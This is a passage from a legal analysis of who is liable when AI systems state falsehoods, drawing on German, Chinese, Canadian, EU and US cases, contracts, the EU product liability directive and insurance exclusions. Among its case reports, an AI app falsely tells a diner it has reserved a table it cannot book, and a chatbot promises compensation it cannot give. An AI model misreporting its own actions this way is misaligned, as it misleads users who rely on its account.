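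The court also attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. This argument from control is not very strong on its own because, as Aesthetify objected in the Hamm case, controlling an algorithm does not mean controlling each sentence it produces. The court's narrower point is better. Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting any of their authors, but it did not do so even after the publishers complained. A careful deployer might run this citation check, which would have exposed the first source immediately.

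The court also rejected the argument that search engines' importance to the internet justified milder treatment, because links already make the web navigable and the overview is an extra. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees this point as the strength of the reasoning, since search engines' earlier privilege rested on necessity. The court's argument may weaken, though, if people come to depend on AI answers as they did on lists of links.

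Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court applied an old rule of German press law, under which a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only a newspaper's front page. The overview also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The judge in Keene's Illinois case rejected Google's argument about links for similar reasons.

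### A false statement with no other author

The publishers could not sue the law firm whose article Google had cited, because the article did not mention them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers also could not have made it act on false claims that took some investigation to disprove. The court treated this gap in protection as a further reason not to extend the search-engine rule to AI Overviews. Baughman makes a similar argument against applying Section 230 to invented claims in the United States.

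The argument covers variants (b) and (d), where no author has accused the roofing firm of anything, but not variant (a), where the firm can sue whoever wrote the false page. But the Munich court went further than this argument required. Google had argued that some of the overview's claims came from complaints on review sites about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor customer service. The judges replied that Google had still made those claims its own, because it had used the reviews to write new sentences that did not appear in them word for word.

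By that reasoning, a chatbot that rewords a false web page makes its own statement. American courts applying the material contribution test might well decide otherwise. The Munich court gave the point only a short paragraph, and it is probably the easiest part of the judgment for Google to attack.

The burden of proof also helped the publishers. When a factual claim damages someone's reputation, German law normally requires the person who made it to show that it is true, and anonymous reviews were not enough to show this. American plaintiffs usually have to prove that the claim is false. The publishers lost on the claim that they worked with a debt collector because the court thought it too harmless to shift the burden, and they had not shown that it was false. They lost on another claim because neither overview contained it.

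The court classed the main accusation, that the shop was known for dubious practices, as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one rested on a false connection to other companies. The judges added that an algorithm had produced the statement, so it did not express anyone's conviction, and that Google offered it mainly for business reasons. The court therefore gave free speech less weight. Ayres and Balkin reach a similar conclusion about American libel law.

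### An order without fault or damages

To grant this kind of injunction, the court had to find that Google had caused an unlawful interference and might do so again, but not that Google had been careless or otherwise at fault. The publishers therefore did not need expert evidence about what a reasonable AI company would have done, which Walters lacked in his suit against OpenAI.

The publishers received no damages. Any fine for a repeat goes to the state, and to claim for lost sales the publishers would have to bring separate proceedings and prove intent or negligence. A roofing firm with a similar order could stop a chatbot from repeating the invented lawsuit, but the order would not compensate the firm for customers it had already lost. An order is easier to justify without a finding of fault when it only requires a company to stop.

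The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this may affect search companies more than the question of whose statement the overview was. A company that has to check each serious complaint against its sources needs staff or software to do so, and an online form that asks for more information three weeks later is not enough.

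Google said in June that it planned to appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling on allegations of false* (So, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general. No appeal ruling seems to have followed by early December. German interim cases end at the higher regional court, so this one cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice unless the parties also go through a full trial. The Hamm case about the clinic's chatbot is more likely to get there first, and Vetrugno expects it to.

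### The EU hosting privilege

Google might also have hoped for protection under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers companies that store information at a user's request. These companies are not liable for illegal content if they don't know about it, or if they remove it promptly once they do. The rule resembles the American one for bookshops and protects companies less than Section 230 does.

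The Munich court gave two reasons why the hosting privilege did not protect Google. First, the overview was Google's own, so Google had done more than host other people's information. Second, the privilege does not protect even a genuine host from an injunction, because the article expressly lets courts order a company to end or prevent a violation.

The privilege could still matter in variant (a). Suppose a website's chatbot quotes word for word a customer's false review of the roofer from a forum the website hosts. The website has a good argument that it owes no damages for the time before it learned the review was false, but a court could order it to take the review down. If the chatbot turns three such reviews into a paragraph with a warning at the end, the Munich reasoning suggests that the paragraph counts as the website's own statement.

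### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich judgment, a court in Berlin described the same Google feature very differently. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026) belongs to a group that sells well-known perfumes. It argued that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly because AI Overviews, and the more conversational AI Mode, answered requests for "scent twins" of its perfumes with lists of cheaper imitations and links to the sellers.

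EU trademark law forbids a company from using another company's mark for its own business, but courts find use only if the company controls how the mark is used and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that Google does not itself use a mark when it lets advertisers choose the mark as a keyword. The Berlin court thought the same reasoning applied to the AI overviews. In its view, a reasonably attentive user would see them as a new format for search results, not as Google advertising perfume, even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. Paid advertisements for imitations above some of the overviews did not change this.

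The court also held that Google had no decisive influence over the content of the texts, which depended only on what other people had published and on the patterns the AI recognized in it. It wrote that Google did not influence the choice of sources either. These statements are hard to reconcile with the Munich finding that only Google could influence the algorithms. They also describe the technology less accurately, because Google's software selects which pages to fetch and Google trained the model that summarizes them.

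The Berlin judges had to distinguish an earlier trademark case about the bag maker Ortlieb. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice had held that the operator of an online shop's internal search was itself using the trademark, partly because its software chose results by analysing customers' behaviour. The Berlin court saw no comparable influence in Google's case. But if automated analysis of customers' behaviour counts as the shop's own choice, it is not obvious why Google's automated analysis of web pages should be treated differently.

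### Staying within the sources

The law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) finds the two rulings compatible. The texts in the Berlin case largely kept to the content of the ordinary search results, while the overviews in the Munich case contained accusations that appeared in none of them. On this reading, a company remains an intermediary if its software summarizes faithfully but becomes the author if the software adds claims.

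Neither court adopted this rule, though it would be sensible because it would give companies a reason to check summaries against their sources and would make someone responsible for each claim. In Berlin, the outcome depended on what users expect from a search engine, and the judges did not check each sentence against its source. In Munich, the court also held Google responsible for claims that may have come from customer reviews.

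The different fields of law limit the comparison further. A newspaper that prints its own list of cheap perfumes that smell like famous ones would not normally infringe a trademark, because it is not selling perfume. The Berlin court could therefore have agreed with Munich that the AI texts were Google's own words and still have rejected the trademark claim. And if an overview had falsely reported that one of the imitators had been convicted of fraud, the Berlin court's reasoning about commercial use would not have settled whether Google was responsible. The Berlin claimant did not sue over a false statement about a person or firm, and it made clear that it was not complaining about any failure to act after notice.

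Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, which it finds closer to how AI-assisted search works in practice and to the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could lead companies to suppress too much, which is a reasonable concern. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI transparency, which does not treat everything a model generates as written by its provider. The code is weaker support, because rules on labelling AI text do not determine who must correct a false accusation in it.

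### Grok and Campact

LG Hamburg (2025), the first of these German injunctions, concerned a public post by Grok on the social network X. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user with a list of German organizations described as heavily dependent on state money. The list included Campact, a campaign group, with the comment that a high share of the group's funds came from the federal government. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, private donations finance the group.

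The court banned the statement on 23 September without a hearing. The burden of proof again fell on the company, and xAI submitted nothing, although it had the chance. It made no difference that an AI had written the post. The judges thought readers would give the post particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. They held xAI responsible because it ran the account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there.

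The Hamburg order is weak authority because its reasons take up nine short paragraphs, and xAI did not argue its side and could still challenge the order. Heise online reported that the main proceedings were still pending. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* points out that the court could apply ordinary press law because the statement had been posted publicly, which makes the order less useful to a roofing firm whose customers read answers in private chats.

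The court also never asked where the claim about Campact came from. Grok may have invented it or copied it from another user's post, but under the court's reasoning xAI was responsible either way for whatever appeared on its own account. A defence based on bad inputs would therefore have been unlikely to succeed.

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle break competition law. PPC Land reports that the surgeon who brought the case lost because the overview was not false.

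### The Hangzhou chatbot that promised to pay

Cai writes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk of invented claims. The provider won in the best-known Chinese case, so that ruling fits Cai's description only loosely.

On 29 June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got false information about its main campus. The chatbot also promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specializes in online disputes. It admitted the mistake when Liang showed it the university's admissions brochure. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan, about $1,400. *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元* (黎, 2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, describes the case.

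The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that in the circumstances of this case the promise did not count as the company's either. The result could therefore differ in other cases. Customers would not expect a company to pay 100,000 yuan for each wrong answer its chatbot gives, but they might well believe a shop's chatbot that offers a 10% discount.

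The court then had to choose between fault and product liability. It held that the company supplied a service and not a product, so Liang had to show fault. Liang had also suffered only financial loss, which made it necessary to show that the company had broken a duty of care. The court set out three duties:

- A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, but has no general duty to check whether its chatbot's answers are accurate.
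- It must warn users prominently about the limits of the service.
- It must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

The court found that the company had met its duties. Judging a company by common industry measures has the same weakness as the Georgia court's approach in *Walters*. Under the warning duty, a general notice also counts for more than Google's links did in the Munich court. But Liang was a user who had seen the warnings and received the false answer, while the publishers were outsiders and the false statements about them were read by other people. The Hangzhou ruling does not settle what a Chinese roofing firm could recover for an invented lawsuit.

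The law professor Tao Qian, interviewed by 张 (2026) in *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导*, defended the fault rule on the same ground, that chatbots are services. Her colleague Zhang Linghan added that a platform cannot excuse itself simply by calling an answer a hallucination, particularly if the platform led users to rely on the answer unreasonably. She would base each company's duty of care on how general the model is, how risky the use is and how the product was designed.

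The interview began with a diner in Zhenjiang. In May 2026 an AI app told the diner that it had reserved a table, and gave the time and number of guests. The restaurant had no such booking, because the app could not contact restaurants. When the reporter later tried the same app, it replied that it could not make reservations directly. The company evidently could have made the app give that reply from the start. Under a fault rule, a diner who had travelled a long way for dinner would have a much better claim than Liang had.

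### Ashley MacIsaac's claim in Canada

In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the well-known fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI Overview wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. The software had apparently confused him with another man of the same surname. The First Nation apologized, and MacIsaac has since sued Google.

Canadian libel law suits such a plaintiff better than American law does. He has to show that the words would lower his reputation, referred to him and reached at least one other person. A court then presumes that the words were false and caused harm, and he does not have to prove fault. The defendant has to establish a defence, such as truth or innocent dissemination, which protects a distributor that did not know of the libel and was not careless. Unlike most of the American plaintiffs, MacIsaac can also name a reader who believed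 the statement and an engagement he lost because of it.

The main dispute may be whether Google published the words. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that someone who merely links to a libel does not publish it. A summary that states the accusation in its own sentences is much harder to describe as a link. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is of little help here because it was not a libel case. No court seems to have ruled on MacIsaac's claim yet.

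### Data protection and the duty of accuracy

European data-protection law gives people a way to challenge false statements about them without suing for libel. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

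The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies. Anyone who processes personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Holmen does not need to show that anyone else saw the answer. An American libel claim would require this and would fail, because he asked the question himself.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but noyb replied that a disclaimer does not remove the duty to be accurate. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities had similarly written that such notices help users but do not satisfy the accuracy rule. OpenAI also pointed out that newer versions of ChatGPT search the web, and these no longer repeated the story about Holmen. noyb said the false data might still be inside the model.

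The harder question is what "every reasonable step" requires of a chatbot. Under the regulation, whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which a company uses them, so OpenAI can argue that a language model's purpose is to produce likely text, not to keep a register of facts. That argument is less convincing for a product that millions of people use to look things up. It is also unclear what a company could erase from a model. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to remove the defamatory output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. No authority seems to have published a decision on the complaint.

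The Munich court refused to apply the GDPR because it protects only individuals, and both plaintiffs were companies. A roofer who trades under his own name could therefore use the GDPR to complain that a chatbot had invented a lawsuit against him, but a roofing company could not.

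## Dividing the loss among several parties

People defamed by AI models have mostly sued one company at a time. But the false answer on the home-repair website could easily have several causes. If it does, a court has to decide how much each party owes, and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay.

Suppose the roofing firm proves that it lost $200,000. A data supplier had sold the website (the deployer) a feed of court records in which a closed case still showed as open. The website connected the feed without checking dates, and the developer's model added accusations that the record did not contain. The firm knew about the answer in March but did not complain until June. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the website, 10% to the supplier and 10% to the firm itself, but by then the supplier is insolvent.

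### Shares of fault

Most American states apply comparative fault, which reduces a victim's damages by the victim's own share of the blame. The firm can therefore recover at most $180,000, and how much of that it collects depends on the state.

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $100,000 and the website $60,000. The firm does not recover the supplier's $20,000, so it receives $160,000.

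Under joint and several liability, the firm may collect the whole $180,000 from any defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim contribution, a partial repayment, from the others. Nobody can collect from the supplier, so the developer and the website split its $20,000 share in the ratio of their fault, 5 to 3. The developer pays an extra $12,500 and the website an extra $7,500.

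As a compromise, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, spreads any uncollectable share of the damages over everyone at fault, including the victim.

| Rule | Developer pays | Website pays | Firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Joint and several | $112,500 | $67,500 | $180,000 |
| Unpaid share spread over everyone at fault | $111,111 | $66,667 | $177,778 |

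Many states mix these rules. In Minnesota, where Wolf River Electric is suing Google, a defendant generally owes the whole award only if its fault is greater than 50%. The developer in the example is at exactly 50%, so one more percentage point would expose it to liability for the supplier's and the website's shares too. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still follow an older rule under which a careless victim usually recovers nothing in a negligence claim, so a firm that was 10% at fault for its own loss could recover nothing.

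These rules all developed in negligence cases. In libel, everyone who takes part in publishing a statement is traditionally liable for it, and a victim's delay in complaining mostly affects the amount of damages. It is an open question how a court would combine the negligence and libel rules when the fault lies in a model's design.

The case for joint and several liability is strong when the missing party is a supplier. The website chose the supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the roofing firm had never heard of the supplier. The case is weaker when the missing party bears most of the fault. If a bankrupt website were 80% at fault and the developer 10%, the developer would have to pay the full $180,000. Developers would probably respond by turning away small customers or charging them more. Many state legislatures cut the rule back from the 1980s onwards because of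 results like this.

### Blaming someone who is not in court

Several-only liability also lets the companies use the bad-inputs defence to reduce what they owe, even if they don't win under Section 230 or prove that the data was the only cause. In many states jurors may assign a percentage of fault to someone who hasn't been sued. Suppose an anonymous blogger invented the lawsuit, as in variant (a), and the jury assigns 60% to the blogger, 25% to the developer and 15% to the website. The firm then collects $80,000 of its $200,000, and it loses another $20,000 for every further 10 percentage points assigned to the blogger.

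This doesn't work for an invented claim, where the companies would have to blame each other or the firm.

Settlements further complicate the calculation. Suppose the firm in the original example settles with the developer for $60,000 before trial. Under several-only liability, the website still owes its own $60,000 share, so the firm receives $120,000 in total. Under joint and several liability, some states deduct the $60,000 settlement, so the website pays $120,000 and the firm receives $180,000. Others deduct the developer's whole share of the fault, so the website pays $80,000 and the firm receives $140,000. A victim who settles for a small sum with the party most at fault can therefore lose a good deal, depending on the state.

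### What developers' contracts shift

Companies can rearrange these shares among themselves by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover some or all of another party's loss.

OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms, in their 2025 versions, resemble each other on the points that matter here. (Developers revise such terms often, so a deployer needs to check the version it accepted.)

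- **Responsibility for output.** Both make the business customer responsible for evaluating answers before using them. Anthropic's also require the customer to warn its own users that factual statements may be false.
- **Indemnity from the developer.** Both companies promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. Neither promise extends to libel.
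- **Indemnity from the customer.** OpenAI's terms make the customer cover claims arising from the customer's own application. Anthropic's concentrate on the data a customer supplies and on uses that break the rules.
- **Cap.** Both generally limit liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms for individual users set the limit at the past year's payments or $100, whichever is greater.

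Google also offers cloud customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims over generated output. Developers have understandable reasons to stop at intellectual property. Copyright suits frightened business customers, and a developer can estimate that risk from its own training data. It is much less able to predict what people will ask a customer's chatbot about, for example, local roofers.

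A contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees can undo a jury's division of fault. Suppose the website pays $24,000 a year for the model, and the firm collects the entire $180,000 from the website under joint and several liability. The website would ordinarily claim $112,500 back from the developer. If the cap covers that claim, the website recovers only $24,000 and bears $156,000, although the jury found it only 30% at fault. A court might refuse to apply the cap, for example if the developer was grossly negligent, and many states require very clear wording before one company must indemnify another for the other's own carelessness. But a small website can't count on winning that argument.

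These contract terms don't reduce what the roofing firm can claim from the developer, because a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. They apply afterwards, when the developer and the website argue about who reimburses whom. They affect the firm only indirectly, because a website that has to bear most of the loss is more likely to go bankrupt before paying.

### The European Union's new rules

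European Union product liability law will soon settle several of these questions, but only for some kinds of harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

That cut-off is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a product that stays the same after it is sold. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, even if the change came through a software update or the system's own continued learning. A chatbot launched in 2024 could therefore come under the new rules when its operator replaces the underlying model. The operator may answer that it planned for such replacements in its original risk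 assessment, since a change it foresaw there may not count as substantial.

The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble names AI systems. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed, or puts its name on one as the maker. A home-repair website with its own branded chatbot would therefore normally be a manufacturer, and so would the developer of the underlying model.

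Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so a website using a volunteer project's model would be unable to share the damages with the model's makers.

### Data feeds and information

The directive's definition of a component includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A live feed of court records seems similar if a chatbot needs it to answer questions about current lawsuits. The manufacturer must also have integrated the feed or consented to its integration. Recommending a brand of feed, or merely making a connection technically possible, does not count as consent.

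If a defective feed makes the chatbot defective, the feed's supplier is liable along with the chatbot's manufacturer. The supplier avoids liability if it proves that the fault lay in the chatbot's design or in the instructions the manufacturer gave it. This is close to the American rule on component suppliers.

Information, by contrast, is not a product. The new directive's preamble excludes the content of media files and e-books, which protects journalists and reviewers whose pages a model learned from. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

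A developer will surely argue that its chatbot's answer is like the horseradish column. It will say that information hurt the homeowner who fell through the fibre-cement roof, and that the software worked. The traffic data example seems to me a good reply, because wrong traffic data usually does harm by telling a driver something false, yet the directive expressly covers it. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is also liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the directive does not directly address a chatbot's sentences, and a national court will probably have to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice.

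Training data is hard to classify as either a component or information. Developers build datasets into their models, and a component can be intangible, but a collection of articles is also close to pure information.

### Several parties under the directive

Suppose the homeowner is in Germany, the fall costs them $200,000, and a court finds them 10% at fault for ignoring a visible crack. The directive lets the court reduce the award to $180,000. It also imposes joint and several liability, so the homeowner can collect the full $180,000 from either the website or the developer, and whichever pays can seek contribution from the others under national law.

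It also stops manufacturers from reducing their liability by blaming someone who is not in court. If a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability stays the same. The homeowner's award would not shrink if a prankster had planted a page about the strength of old roofs. A contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person either. Companies can still divide the loss among themselves, and small software makers can have their business customers agree not to seek repayment from them.

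General warnings protect defendants less than they might in America. Defectiveness depends on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and the preamble adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, the release of a better model does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so showing that a newer version refuses the roof question would not be enough.

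### Harm that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. The preamble rules out claims for financial loss alone, and the directive does not list damage to reputation. The roofing firm therefore cannot claim under it, both because it is a company and because it lost only trade and reputation. It would have to use national law, as the Munich publishers did against Google.

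There may be a narrow exception for individuals. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a man could try a claim if a chatbot falsely described him as a child murderer and this led to diagnosed depression. He would have to show that the chatbot lacked the safety people may expect and that the false answer caused his illness. Courts might resist such a claim, seeing it as a libel claim presented as personal injury.

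The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more. It would have eased fault-based claims under national law by giving victims access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It would also have covered losses other than injury and property damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

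Members of the European Parliament fought over its revival in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't give victims, such as a defamed roofer, a right to damages. A new proposal might not focus on false statements either, since much of the renewed interest comes from incidents with AI agents. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, introduces an interview on the subject with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei by pointing to harm during testing, before any product is on sale.

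### The state of national law

The EU Product Liability Directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and the deadline is 9 December 2026. Many countries will miss it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from about August, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation, twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken early steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

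Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law applies from 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Sweden planned to vote on 25 November on a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

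In a country that has not yet implemented the directive, an injured homeowner would normally have to rely on the old law, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. National courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses may be able to sue the state for its delay.

### Proving what the model wrote

Every rule so far works only if the victim can show what the chatbot told people, which is often the hardest thing to prove. The answer appeared on a stranger's screen and may have been generated only once. The company may since have replaced the model, changed its instructions or updated the pages it searches.

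Repeating the question is a weak substitute for the original records. If the false lawsuit appears in 5% of answers, the firm's expert could ask 20 times and still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it. The expert would have to ask 59 times to bring that chance below 5%. If the developer has replaced the model in the meantime, even a thousand answers without the lawsuit would prove little about the version the homeowner used in January. The firm needs the old version, the settings, the instructions and the pages the software fetched, all of which the companies hold.

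A sensible victim would save a dated screenshot showing the exact question, get the names of customers who saw the answer, and write to the developer and the website at once, asking them to keep their records. In the American federal courts, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it doesn't and the data is permanently lost, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Routine deletion before anyone complained normally carries no penalty.

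Developers have good reason to delete chats, because people tell chatbots private things. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, and the company objected that this endangered its users' privacy. A developer could ease the conflict by keeping retired model versions and records of its settings, which reveal nothing about users, for a few years and deleting most conversations sooner.

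The EU directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use.

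The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Under the preamble, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof hard. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts word this threshold less strictly, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the chatbot had told the homeowner to keep off the roof.

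Missing logs can lead to a presumption, but only if a law required the product to be able to record its operation. The EU's AI Act requires this of high-risk systems, and a chatbot that recommends roofers is probably not high-risk.

The choice between several-only liability and joint and several liability also affects who has to argue over this evidence. Under several-only liability, the firm's recovery depends on each party's percentage of fault, so it has to contest every attempt to shift blame to a supplier that cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, it needs to prove its claim against only one solvent defendant, and the companies, which have the logs, can dispute their shares among themselves.

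### Insurance

Insurance often determines whether a small deployer can pay its share. American businesses usually carry a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries to customers and normally covers libel under the heading "personal and advertising injury". For years most of these policies did not mention AI, so they might have covered its mistakes by default.

Insurance coverage for AI is changing. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and Fenwick, a law firm, finds that insurers more often address AI by excluding it than by covering it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions of the exclusions, which would affect the roofing firm and the homeowner differently.

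| Exclusion | What it removes | Roofing firm's libel claim | Homeowner's broken leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Excluded | Not affected |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the products part of the policy | Not affected | Excluded from that part |

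The wording covers harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so the wording would probably cover a libel that the website's chatbot wrote from an accurate court record.

Large developers may gain little from the standard policy because it generally excludes libel by companies whose business is publishing or internet search. They need specialist cover for professional errors, but the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for that market. The exclusion applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI, so a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's accusation could be uninsured.

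Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, expects them to spread because the industry relies heavily on the standard forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions insurers might refuse to cover some risks altogether. Some insurers will probably charge extra to cover AI instead, since a policy that excludes it is becoming hard to sell to a business that uses it throughout its operations.

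The choice of liability rule matters far more to the roofing firm if the website is uninsured. If the website and the data supplier both go bankrupt, the firm receives $100,000 under several-only liability. Under joint and several liability, it still receives $180,000, all from the developer.
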